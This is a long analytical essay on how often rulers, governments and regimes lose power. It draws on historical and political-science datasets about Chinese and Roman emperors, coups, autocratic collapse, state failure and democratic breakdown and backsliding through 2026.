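A ruler can lose office while the constitution, the regime and the state all survive. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022 through routine changes that left its political system intact. In September of that year, Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Paul-Henri Damiba, an officer who had taken power in a coup eight months earlier, and Burkina Faso remained under military rule. This was an irregular exit, meaning a loss of office outside the accepted rules. In December 2024, rebels drove President Bashar al-Assad out of Syria, an irregular exit that also brought down a regime and ended more than fifty years of rule by his family. Counts of "government turnover" can give very different rates depending on which of these events they include.

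### Emperors in China and Rome

The longest continuous record of rulers losing power comes from China. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, reports that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BC to 1911. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, and half of the rest within the next ten. A reign therefore had about a 6.7 percent chance of ending each year and lasted about 14 years on average.

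The constant rate is surprising because a person's risk of dying rises with age, and age at accession made no difference to the length of a reign. Haywood's team also tested whether a mixture of secure and insecure rulers could explain the pattern. They still favoured a constant rate, and concluded that a stable society does not need a secure ruler.

Roman emperors faced more violence. Of the 69 who ruled between Augustus and Theodosius, who died in 395, 43 died by murder, suicide or in battle. Researchers agree that the danger was greatest at the start of a reign and rose again after about 13 years, but they disagree about how to model it. The engineer Joseph Saleh fitted a mixture of two Weibull distributions. In his model, the risk of violent death falls with time for 88 percent of emperors, and nearly all the deaths among the other 12 percent come around the fifteenth year. Ramos, Costa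 and colleagues (2020), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, object that Saleh's survival curve eventually drops to zero, which implies that every emperor who lived long enough would die violently, although Augustus ruled for 40 years and probably died of natural causes. They treat natural deaths as censored cases and estimate that a quarter of emperors would never have met a violent end.

For the rest, they use a power law, in which the hazard is inversely proportional to the time since accession. The annual hazard is about 38 percent one year after accession and 4 percent after ten years, then jumps at 13 years and falls again. On both this curve and Saleh's, violence ends 16 to 18 percent of reigns in the first year and about half within ten years. The curves differ mainly over very long reigns. At 40 years, 12 percent of emperors have escaped a violent death on Saleh's curve and 25 percent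 on the power law.

The late rise is based on few emperors. Saleh's second group amounts to eight or nine, and several of the deaths at that stage are those of Nero, Domitian and Valens, who all died violently after 13 to 15 years. The evidence for a power law is also weak. When Ramos and colleagues added the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, they needed five segments to fit the data, and a curve with that many segments can fit almost any shape. There is better evidence that emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who took it by other means.

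The Roman and Chinese findings can both be right, because the Chinese study counts every end of a reign and the Roman studies count only violent ones. A falling risk of murder and a rising risk of natural death could together keep the total risk of a reign ending roughly constant.

### Modern leaders and cabinets

*Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, lists the people who held effective power in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, whatever their titles. Rafael Trujillo, for example, appears as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although another man was president. The dataset has 3,025 terms in office, with a median of 729 days (about two years) and a mean of 4.2 years. If leaders' chance of losing power stayed constant over time, that mean would imply a median of 2.9 years. The real distribution has more very short terms and more very long ones, as one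 would expect when a list combines prime ministers, term-limited presidents and dictators.

Of 2,853 leaders' terms, 69 percent ended according to the accepted rules, 20 percent ended irregularly, 9 percent ended through death or illness, and 2.5 percent ended when a foreign state removed the leader. These figures exclude leaders still in office in 2004 and three others whose manner of exit is unknown.

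An updated version runs to the end of 2015, according to the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page, and has 3,409 leaders' terms in 14,707 state-years. Excluding leaders still in office, that is about 22 exits per 100 state-years. The 577 irregular exits by 2004 come to about 4.6 per 100. Of these, 148 came before 1919 and 429 afterwards. If about 50 independent states existed in an average year before 1919, the rate of irregular exits fell from roughly 7 per 100 state-years to 4.

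Soldiers carried out about 60 percent of the irregular removals after 1918, while rebels accounted for 13 percent and popular protest for 7 percent. Leaders who had come to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to leave that way as other leaders. In the year after leaving office, 93 percent of leaders who left by the rules escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 19 percent of those removed irregularly.

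Parliamentary democracies change governments far more often than countries have irregular exits. In a 1990 study, Gary King and three other political scientists examined 314 post-war cabinets in 15 parliamentary democracies, which lasted about a year and a half on average. They treated a cabinet as censored if it ended within a year of the date when the law required an election, because the approaching election may have ended it before a political crisis could. Italy had 67 governments between July 1946 and October 2022, an average of less than 14 months each, and remained the same republic. West Germany and then reunified Germany had nine chancellors between 1949 and May 2025, about one every eight years.

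How often governments end depends on what counts as a new government. Robert Menzies was Australia's prime minister continuously from 1949 to 1966 and won seven general elections. If each election starts a new government, he led seven, which lasted a little over two years on average. If only a change of prime minister counts, he led one government for 16 years.

### What counts as a coup

The most widely used list of coups comes from Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military, or by other elites inside the state, to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who held Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. The definition excludes rebels who capture a capital, foreign invaders, and crowds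 that force a president to resign. Assad's fall was therefore an irregular exit but not a coup.

They combined 14 earlier lists, removed duplicates, and rejected nearly two-thirds of the remaining 1,259 alleged events. They found no evidence that 171 of the events had happened. Another 167 never went beyond plots, rumours or other activity short of an open attempt, and 153 were rebel attacks. They also dropped cases in which leaders already in office seized extra powers. Only seven attempts on the final list were missing from all the earlier ones.

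There were 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, and 227 of them succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe only 12. The Correlates of War list of countries gives about 9,100 country-years for that period, so a country's average yearly risk was about 5 percent for an attempt and 2.5 percent for a successful coup. Few countries were close to that average. By 2015, Bolivia had had 23 attempts, Argentina 20 and Sudan 14, while about half the world's countries had had none.

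A broader definition nearly doubles the total. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realised coups and 408 attempts between 1945 and early 2026, plus 281 conspiracies. Its categories include seizures of power by a country's own leader. It classed the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 as an attempted coup, but Powell and Thyne's definition seems to exclude it because the rioters were trying to keep the sitting president in power.

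### The decline in coups and the rise since 2020

In the 1970s the world had about a dozen coup attempts a year, and about half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* After 2010 there were four or five attempts a year. Because the number of countries also grew, a country's yearly risk of an attempt fell even more steeply, from about 8 percent to a little over 2 percent.

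After the Cold War, the superpowers no longer had the same reason to back friendly officers, and donors became readier to suspend aid to military governments and refuse them recognition. Soldiers who took power often gave it up quickly. As many as half of the countries that had coups after 1990 were democracies within three years, according to *The Return of Military Regimes* (Powell 2024). Africa had no coup attempts in 2007 or 2018.

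Coups then became much more common in Africa. Soldiers took power there 11 times between 2020 and 2025, twice each in Mali and Burkina Faso, and once each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. The last two came in October and November 2025, and an attempt in Benin failed that December. The only successful coup elsewhere in those six years was in Myanmar in 2021.

Africa's 54 countries had 11 successful coups in six years, a rate of 3.4 percent per country per year. Powell and Thyne's figures imply 87 successful African coups between 1950 and 2010, in roughly 2,500 country-years, or 3.5 percent a year. Africa's recent rate is therefore close to its long-run average and looks exceptional mainly in comparison with the quiet years just before it. Worldwide, there were 12 successful coups in the same six years, or about 1 percent per country per year, less than half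 the average for 1950 to 2010.

Researchers disagree about whether one coup encourages the next. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* suggests that officers copied each other's success. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, attributes the recent cluster to coincidence among countries already prone to coups. Chance could explain the cluster only if coups were already fairly common. According to Axios' *Coups are making a comeback*, the world never had more than two successful coups in a year between 2015 and 2020, then had nine from 2021 to 2023. If the underlying rate had been two a year, the chance of nine or more in three years would be about 15 percent, but at one a year it would be less than half a percent. The Journal of Democracy essay also accepts that international norms against coups have weakened, which would raise the rate everywhere even without copying.

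The new military rulers are also staying longer. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites research finding that between 2002 and 2020 the median coup leader gave up power after 22 days. The leaders of Chad and Gabon have since held elections that kept them in office, and by March 2026 none of the other coups since 2020 had led to civilian rule. Surveys in 39 African countries found that 54 percent of people would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power, though most of that group want the soldiers to leave afterwards.

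On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger fought for several hours in the capital against forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in a 2023 coup. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) calls the fighting an apparent attempt to seize power, while ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes a mutiny by young soldiers. A mutiny over pay or conditions would not count as a coup attempt. Powell provisionally added the event to the dataset as an attempt.

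That brings the worldwide total since 1950 to about 496. The news site Noon Post gives 492, apparently before the coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. Adding those two and the failed attempts in Benin and Niger gives 496. The total implies only about 2.5 attempts a year since 2010, fewer than the Institute for Advanced Study's four or five, so the two counts can't cover the same events. Powell has announced substantial revisions to the data.

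### When an autocracy falls

Many coups replace a ruler without ending the regime. Researchers who study autocracies call a coup "reshuffling" when one officer takes over from another and the same group stays in charge, even if the new leader promises elections. Traoré's coup in Burkina Faso is a likely example.

A 2014 dataset by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz separates these cases from the fall of a regime. It defines an autocratic regime by the group that controls it, such as an officer corps or a ruling party, and the rules that group uses to pick leaders and policies. It covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. If about 60 were still in power at the end and about 70 existed in an average year, some 220 fell in 4,600 country-years, a yearly risk of about 5 percent.

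The risk depends heavily on who rules. In a 1999 study, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. If the risk were the same every year, those averages would mean yearly risks of 11, 7 and 4 percent. She argues that most officers value the army's unity more than holding office, so they return to the barracks when a serious split develops. A dictator's personal followers have no such institution to return to, so they tend to cling to power until he dies or someone overthrows him. Ruling parties last longest because rival factions do better by sharing power than by fighting over it.

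The lifespan of monarchies is harder to summarise. Iraq's monarchy fell in 1958 and Libya's in 1969, but the royal families of Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Jordan and Oman still rule. These surviving monarchies are censored cases, meaning their final length is unknown, so averaging only the fallen ones would underestimate how long monarchies last.

About half of the regime changes in the 2014 data replaced one autocracy with another, so a forecaster who expects a dictatorship to fall should not assume that a democracy will follow. These changes can have almost no effect on a country's score on scales of democracy. On the 21-point Polity scale, Iran moved only from −10 to −6 after its 1979 revolution, and Cuba from −9 to −7 after Fidel Castro took power. Goemans and colleagues counted cases in which a leader's irregular exit was followed within a year by an irregular entry. They found almost 30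 percent more of these than crossings between democracy and autocracy on the Polity scale, and the two lists overlapped little.

Cherif and Barley used that scale to measure how long countries kept the same type of government between 1946 and 2008. These periods lasted an average of 10.7 years in autocracies, 10.2 in democracies and 5.0 in countries between the two. A peaceful reform can end a period, so these figures overstate how often regimes fall, but they suggest that half-democratic governments are the least stable.

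### Forecasting state failure

Since 1994, the US government has funded a group of scholars, first called the State Failure Task Force and later the Political Instability Task Force, to forecast political crises. The group defines "state failure" as the start of any of four kinds of event: a revolutionary war, an ethnic war, a genocide or similar mass killing that targets a political group, or an adverse regime change. The last category covers large, sudden moves toward autocracy and the near-total collapse of central authority. A country can therefore fail several times in this sense without state death.

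About three such episodes began in an average year between 1955 and 2003, or roughly 2 percent of the countries in the study. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published the task force's forecasting model, which uses only four facts about a country:

- its type of regime
- its infant mortality
- whether its neighbours are at war
- whether the state discriminates against a minority

The model predicted whether countries would stay stable two years ahead with more than 80 percent accuracy. Regime type was the strongest predictor, and divided partial democracies had by far the highest risk of instability.

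Because state failure is rare, 80 percent accuracy still produces many false alarms. Suppose three out of 160 countries are about to fail, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the failing countries and 80 percent of the stable ones. It would flag two or three of the failing countries and about 31 of the stable ones. A flagged country would have a 7 percent chance of failing, and an unflagged one about half a percent. The model would still be useful for deciding where to look.

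The model's four facts change slowly, so it identifies vulnerable countries better than it predicts when a crisis will come. LSE's *What Predicts a Coup*, a student study of 150 countries over four decades, found that rapid political and economic change predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone, but concluded that nobody can forecast their exact timing.

Putting all these events on one scale shows how much the word "turnover" hides.

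| Event | Countries and years | Events per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|
| End of a cabinet | 15 parliamentary democracies, post-war | About 65 |
| Any exit by a leader | All states, 1875–2015 | 22 |
| Fall of an autocratic regime | Autocracies, 1946–2010 | About 5 |
| Irregular exit | All states, 1875–2004 | 4.6 |
| Successful coup | All states, 1950–2010 | 2.5 |
| Start of a state failure | All but the smallest states, 1955–2003 | About 2 |

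### Coup risk in a poor country and a rich one

The worldwide averages are a poor guide to any one country, because the risk of a coup depends strongly on income. A poor country is better compared with the 29 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in July 2020, a month before the first of the recent coups. From then to the end of 2025, a total of about 160 country-years, those countries had 10 of the world's 12 successful coups. That is a yearly risk of 6.3 percent and a 10-year risk of 48 percent. In the rest of the world, the yearly risk was about 0.2 percent.

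The 6.3 percent annual rate is probably too high for a forecast, because the period it covers begins just as coups became more common. Africa's average annual rate since 1950, about 3.5 percent, would give a 10-year risk of 30 percent. The risk also depends on a country's own history. Only eight of the 29 countries had a coup, and two of those eight had a second. Malawi, one of the 29, has never had a successful coup.

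None of the 20 countries that were rich democracies in 1960, including the United States, Japan and most of western Europe, had a successful coup from 1961 to 2025. Those 1,300 country-years give only an upper limit on the risk. The risk is unlikely to be above 0.23 percent a year, because at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no coup in that time. Over 50 years, that limit amounts to 11 percent.

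A best guess would be lower. French generals in Algiers tried and failed to overthrow Charles de Gaulle's government in April 1961. If we count that as the only attempt and give it the usual even chance of success, the yearly risk is about 0.04 percent and the 50-year risk is 2 percent. If the count started in 1950, it would be unclear whether to count May 1958 as another attempt. The threat of an army landing in Paris helped bring de Gaulle to power that month, although parliament voted him in legally.

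John Londregan and Keith Poole found that coups between 1950 and 1982 were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. Dividing Africa's annual rate of 3.5 percent by 21 gives 0.17 percent a year, or 8 percent over 50 years. This estimate is probably too high for a rich democracy, because the study covers the decades when coups were most common and its richest group was not limited to democracies.

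## When democracies break down, and whether wealth protects them

A coup can end a democracy, and so can an elected government that cancels elections or rigs them until it cannot lose. Both are democratic breakdowns, meaning changes from democracy to autocracy. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed in 1959 that democracy was more likely to last in richer countries. Political scientists have since tried to measure how much wealth lowers the yearly risk of breakdown. They disagree about whether the past record still applies when the governments of rich democracies weaken courts, legislatures and the press.

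### Przeworski's income threshold

In *Democracy and Development* (2000), Adam Przeworski and three co-authors classified the regimes of 141 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships. A democracy needed an elected chief executive, an elected legislature, more than one party, and evidence that its rulers could lose. A country where the same party had won every election counted as a dictatorship unless that party later lost and gave up power under the same electoral rules. Botswana's ruling party won every election from independence in 1966 until 2024, so the book lists Botswana as a dictatorship. Because the party lost in 2024, the book's test would now reclassify those years as democratic.

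The risk of breakdown fell steeply as income rose. In a 1996 essay, the team gave the expected lifespan of a democracy at each level of income per head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences. The last column converts those lifespans to yearly risks.

| Income per head | Expected life of a democracy | Yearly risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.5 years | 12% |
| $1,000–2,000 | 16 years | 6% |
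| $2,000–4,000 | 33 years | 3% |
| $4,000–6,000 | 100 years | 1% |
| Above $6,055 | No breakdowns | Unknown, but probably below 0.4% |

Argentina's income was $6,055 a head in 1975, the year before its army seized power. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi counted 32 democracies that spent a combined 736 years above that level without a breakdown. As with coups, a record with no endings gives only an upper limit on the risk. If the risk were 0.4 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no breakdown in 736 years, and that risk would still amount to 18 percent over 50 years. Most of the 736 years come from American allies during the Cold War, so they are not independent of one another.

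The threshold is the income of the richest democracy that has failed. Any list of failed democracies would produce such a threshold, so it has no special meaning, and it rises whenever a richer democracy fails.

### Whether wealth creates democracy or only preserves it

Rich countries are far more likely than poor ones to be democracies. Many of Lipset's followers concluded that development creates democracy, for example by producing an educated middle class that demands a say in government. Przeworski and Limongi argued that the pattern could arise even if wealth created no democracies. In their data, dictatorships became democracies for many reasons that had little to do with income, but democracies that arose in rich countries survived.

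Democracy can be more common in rich countries even if wealth causes no transitions to it. Suppose every dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year, whatever its income, while democracies break down at a rate of 8 percent a year in poor countries and 0.1 percent in rich ones. In the long run, 20 percent of poor countries (2 ÷ (2 + 8)) and 95 percent of rich ones (2 ÷ (2 + 0.1)) would be democracies.

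Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003 that the data began too late. By 1950 most rich countries were already democracies, which left few rich dictatorships to study. Using data from the mid-nineteenth century onward, they found that higher income made countries more likely both to become democracies and to remain so. Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors then compared each country with itself over time and found that countries did not become more democratic, or more secure as democracies, as they grew richer. They suggested that events centuries ago had put some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy.

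Forecasters can use income without settling this dispute, because income predicts democratic survival whether or not it causes it. The cause matters more for countries that have grown rich quickly. If wealth itself protects democracy, they should be about as safe as countries that have been rich for a century, but if wealth is only a sign of a favourable history, they may be in more danger than their income suggests.

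### Treisman's estimate for the United States

The political scientist Daniel Treisman used countries' income and political history to estimate the risk of breakdown in particular democracies. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), he concluded that the risk in the United States was extremely low. His 2021 draft of the article, *Is democracy in danger?*, gives the detailed estimates.

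He used four measures of democracy because they often disagree. The Polity scale counts countries that score 6 or more as democracies. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties and labels countries free, partly free or not free. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) surveys experts on each country. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy is based on whether a country holds competitive elections in which virtually all adults can vote. On Polity and the Lexical Index, the share of countries that were democracies was above 60 percent in 2018 and 2019, at or near its record. On the other two, it had fallen four or five percentage points from its peak.

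His model has the same form as Fazal's model of state death, except that the baseline risk follows a Weibull curve. It covers 3,656 country-years on the Polity measure. Other things equal, these factors multiply the yearly risk of breakdown.

| Factor | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Twice the income per head | 0.65 |
| One extra percentage point of economic growth | 0.92 |
| Each earlier breakdown of democracy in the country | 4.35 |
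| Each extra point on the Polity scale the year before | 0.84 |
| Each extra point in the neighbours' average Polity score | 0.91 |

Longer experience of democracy also reduced the risk. In the Polity data, 73 percent of all breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 a head.

Treisman then put the latest figures for the United States, mostly from 2018, into the model. The last column assumes the risk stays the same for 50 years.

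| Event | Yearly risk | 50-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Falling below the Lexical Index's standard | 0.00002% | 0.001% |
| Falling below the Polity cut-off | 0.04% | 2% |
| Ceasing to be an electoral democracy on V-Dem | 0.07% | 3% |
| Losing Freedom House's "free" label | 0.6% | 26% |

In the Polity data, no democracy has failed with an estimated risk as low as that of the United States. The closest was Greece in 1949, at 0.21 percent. The estimated risk was 115 times the American level in Germany in 1932 and 234 times in Chile in 1972. Raising the American risk to Chile's level would take an economic contraction of about 62 percent in one year, far worse than the Great Depression.

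These ratios can mislead, because even the democracies that broke down had fairly low estimated risks. The model put Chile's annual risk at 11 percent in the year before General Pinochet's coup, and Germany's at about 5 percent in 1932, the year before Hitler became chancellor. Like forecasts of state failure, the model is better at finding vulnerable countries than at predicting when a crisis will happen.

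The estimates for the United States also differ by a factor of up to 30,000. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, with good reason. A risk of 0.04 percent means one breakdown in 2,500 country-years, and the data contain far fewer country-years than that for democracies as rich and old as the United States. The figure is extrapolated from poorer and younger democracies.

He tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2017 and listing the 20 liberal and 20 electoral democracies at greatest risk. V-Dem's liberal democracies have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as fair elections, while its electoral democracies have fair elections but fall short on the rest. In 2019 and 2020, seven electoral democracies became autocracies, four of which were on his electoral list. Four liberal democracies lost that status, and all four were on his liberal list. These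 results matched or beat those of a machine-learning model that used about 450 variables. But there were only about 40 liberal democracies, so a random list of 20 would have had roughly a 5 percent chance of including all four.

Treisman also doubts two popular warning signs. Public support for democracy did not predict later declines in liberal democracies, though it may in weaker ones. In Hungary, Poland and the United States, support rose while the quality of democracy fell. The best study of politicians abandoning norms of tolerance and restraint covers Latin America, and its result depends on Argentina and Uruguay, where the danger came from radical armies that preferred dictatorship.

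### A century of breakdowns, with outliers

*Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) used a longer record and a simpler model. It covered 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019, and measured income without oil and mineral revenue, which rulers can spend on buying support or repressing opponents. The yearly risks below are calculated from its reported chances that an average democracy of the early twenty-first century would survive 20 years.

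| Income per head | Chance of surviving 20 years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Just over one in three | About 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

The model stops being useful at the highest incomes. The yearly risk falls by about the same amount each time income doubles, and at that pace it reaches zero at about $22,000 and becomes negative above that. The model can support the claim that rich democracies are much safer than poor ones, but it can't show whether a rich democracy's risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

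Turkey is the main exception. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gradually extended his power, using a failed coup in 2016 to justify a crackdown on the opposition, the press and universities. By about 2016 to 2018 the country was no longer an electoral democracy. Its income per head was then 70 percent above Argentina's in 1975 after adjusting for prices, or 23 percent above it in constant US dollars. Turkey's history partly explains the anomaly, because soldiers had overthrown elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and Treisman's model gives great weight to earlier breakdowns.

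Venezuela does not contradict the income finding in the same way, because so much of its wealth came from oil, but it counts more against the idea that a democracy's age protects it. Venezuelans had elected their governments for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and he and his successor Nicolás Maduro dismantled the democracy from within.

Whether Hungary is an exception depends on the measure. V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy from 2018, after eight years under Viktor Orbán, when its income was nearly twice Argentina's in 1975. Brownlee and Miao treated it as a surviving democracy and noted that only one major research team had labelled it an autocracy. By Przeworski's rule, its status in those years would depend on whether Orbán's party gave up power after losing an election.

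### The interwar breakdowns

The 1920s and 1930s are the hardest test of whether wealth and age protect democracies. Nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies ended in those decades or during the Second World War. After allowing for other factors, Brownlee and Miao found that the yearly risk of breakdown was about two percentage points higher between the wars than in later periods.

Between the wars, income was a poor guide to which democracies would fall. By the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates, no country, not even the United States, had yet reached Przeworski's threshold of Argentina's income in 1975, so the threshold can't distinguish the democracies that survived from those that failed. Before the Depression, Germany and Argentina had higher incomes than Finland, Ireland and Czechoslovakia. But the Argentine army overthrew an elected president in 1930 and Hitler ended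 German democracy in 1933, while Finland and Ireland remained democracies, as did Czechoslovakia until Germany dismembered it in 1938 and 1939.

Age separates the cases better. German democracy was only about 15 years old when it fell, as Treisman noted in an article for the website Good Authority. The democracies in Poland, Austria, Estonia and Latvia had lasted between 8 and 16 years. The older parliamentary systems of Britain, Switzerland, the Low Countries and Scandinavia survived the Depression. Some of them fell in 1940, but to German invasion, which neither wealth nor age prevented. Democracies in Finland, Ireland and Czechoslovakia were as young as Germany's and also survived the Depression, so youth raised the risk of collapse but did not decide the outcome.

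A democracy's age also depends on when the count starts. Italy had a parliament from 1861 but gave most men the vote only in 1912, so its democracy was either 61 or about 10 years old when Mussolini took power in 1922. The start date also changes the estimates for the United States. V-Dem dates American democracy from 1921, after women won the vote, so in Treisman's model the country enters the Depression as a young democracy and its yearly risk of breakdown reaches 1 in 8. Polity dates it from the early nineteenth century, and on that measure the risk rises only slightly in the 1930s.

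Good Authority also reported that no democracy had failed after lasting 65 years, or with an income above $22,000 per person. Few democracies in the 1930s were that old, so the age threshold, like the income threshold, is based mainly on evidence from the peaceful decades after 1945.

### Whether backsliding democracies recover

Backsliding is a decline in the quality of a democracy, which may or may not end in breakdown. Brownlee and Miao found 30 cases among countries whose V-Dem electoral score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 over some period between 2000 and 2019. Eight of the 30 ended in breakdown. In another 20 cases, democracy broke down without backsliding first.

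They attribute the recoveries to party competition. A president or prime minister who wants to stay in office indefinitely has to defeat rival parties, and often former allies too, while keeping the army out of politics. In 2013, Rafael Correa of Ecuador seemed likely to become president for life. By 2017 he had dropped his plan to run again and backed a successor, who reversed much of his programme.

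Yascha Mounk, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that many of the 22 had not recovered. In *The Danger Is Real* (2022), he named Hungary, Poland, Brazil, India, the Philippines and the United States as countries where the threat was still present. Their outcomes were not yet known, so counting them as survivors makes backsliding look safer than it is.

V-Dem's classification for 2025 lists Hungary, India and the Philippines as autocracies. If that is right, 11 of the 30 cases ended in breakdown, or 37 percent instead of 27. Brazil changed governments at an election in 2022 and Poland did in 2023, and both countries' scores have been rising since.

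Mounk also argued that backsliding does serious harm even if a democracy survives. Hungary's government drove out one of its best universities, and political violence in the United States rose. In their rebuttal, *A Quiet Consensus*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) accepted that they had underestimated the threat backsliding posed to human rights, but still thought breakdown in rich countries was unlikely. *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), another reply, accepted that wealth protects democracies but said the essay should have separated breakdown from backsliding more sharply.

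### What V-Dem reported in 2026

V-Dem's figures for 2025 are much bleaker than those Treisman or Brownlee and Miao had to explain. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic at the end of the year and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and the other 16, such as Belarus and Afghanistan, were already autocracies. The world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, so 49 percent of countries were democracies, down from Treisman's 52 percent for 2020.

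Five European countries joined the list of declining countries that year: Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. Most of the British decline came from lower scores for freedom of expression and the media. In Slovakia, Robert Fico's government closed the special prosecutor's office and took control of the public broadcasters. Greece had lost its status as a liberal democracy some years earlier, but its decline seems to have paused. Poland was improving but still scored lower than in 2015.

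The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term, and V-Dem reclassified the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. Only six one-year drops anywhere since 2000 have been larger, five after military coups and one after Tunisia's president seized extra powers. The score for Congress's ability to check the president fell by a third to its lowest point in more than a century, while the scores for elections barely changed.

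V-Dem marks its new classification of the United States with a plus sign, which means that the country could still belong in the liberal category given measurement error. The data stop at the end of 2025, so they do not cover Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 or the American midterm elections that November.

The size of the global decline in democracy depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, V-Dem's index is back to its 1995 level, about 10 percent below its 2012 peak. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, mainly because of declines in India and, recently, the United States.

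### How the index works, and whether its experts are too gloomy

The Liberal Democracy Index combines an electoral score with a score for civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The electoral score has five parts: the share of adults who can vote, whether voters choose the officials, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. The first two are matters of record. For the other three, typically five to ten experts per country answer specific questions, such as whether officials harass journalists, on fixed scales. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are unusually strict or unreliable.

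V-Dem takes a weighted average of the five parts, multiplies the parts together, and uses the midpoint of the two results. Multiplying makes one weak part count heavily. If all five parts score 0.9, their average is 0.9 and their product is 0.59, so the electoral score is about 0.75. If freedom of expression alone drops to 0.6, the average falls only to about 0.83, but the product falls to 0.39 and the score to about 0.6. A government that silences the press therefore scores much lower even if it counts votes honestly.

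The method's weakness is that it depends on judgement. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether indicators that need little judgement also show a global decline, and found that they mostly do not. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders facing a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend over time. The number of journalists in jail rose, while the number murdered for their work fell after about 2008. Little and Meng suggest that experts who read constant news about democracy in danger may have become stricter, so that scores fall even where nothing has changed. They also accept that leaders may have moved to subtler methods that election results do not reveal.

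V-Dem's researchers replied that Little and Meng's indicators miss most of what matters. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, showed that the correlation between the two indices was only 0.16 among the more democratic countries. They also tested whether their experts had become more pessimistic in recent years and found no evidence of it. They acknowledge that their adjustment model would not detect all the experts on a country becoming stricter at the same time. To reduce that risk, V-Dem has since 2020 asked new experts to rate selected dates as far back as 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer past.

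*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a survey of American experts, found that those who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest. This suggests that V-Dem does not attract unusually pessimistic people, but the whole profession may still have become more pessimistic. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which estimates democracy scores from observable facts, found no change or at most a modest decline in the world average.

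The dispute matters more for the global trend than for the United States in 2025. A slow drift in experts' standards could explain a decline of a few hundredths of a point over a decade, but it could hardly explain a 24 percent fall in one year. American experts may have changed their standards abruptly, since most political scientists had strong views about the new administration. Little and Meng's indicators would not show whether they did, because elections are the part of American democracy that V-Dem itself rates as stable.

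### How often backsliding ends in breakdown

By V-Dem's count, 15 of the 28 declining democracies (54 percent) have already become autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. Eight of the other 13 had been on the list for two years or less, so some of them may still break down. Excluding those eight, the share is 15 of 20, or 75 percent.

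That sample is also biased because it contains only declines still under way at the end of 2025. It leaves out nine democracies that had declined and then started to improve. Five of them, including Brazil and Poland, turned around without breaking down. The other four broke down first, and three of those restored democracy. Adding the nine gives 19 breakdowns in 37 cases, or 51 percent. The sample also leaves out countries such as Turkey and Russia, where decline stopped after autocracy was firmly in place. Including them would raise the figure.

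This rate differs from Brownlee and Miao's 27 percent partly because the sources define breakdown differently. Brownlee and Miao used the Lexical Index, which counts a country as a democracy while its elections remain competitive, whereas V-Dem also requires adequate freedom of speech and association. They cite an earlier V-Dem study in which more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down, but also research by Kurt Weyland, who found that only 6 of 30 populist leaders in the Americas and Europe had destroyed democracy.

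None of these rates is specific to rich countries. V-Dem describes at least eight of the 28 as liberal democracies when their decline began, and only two of those, Hungary and Serbia, have broken down. But five of the eight joined the list only in 2025. The comparison suggests that stronger democracies resist breakdown better, although there are too few cases, observed for too short a time, to estimate how much better.

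### What models of breakdown can say about erosion

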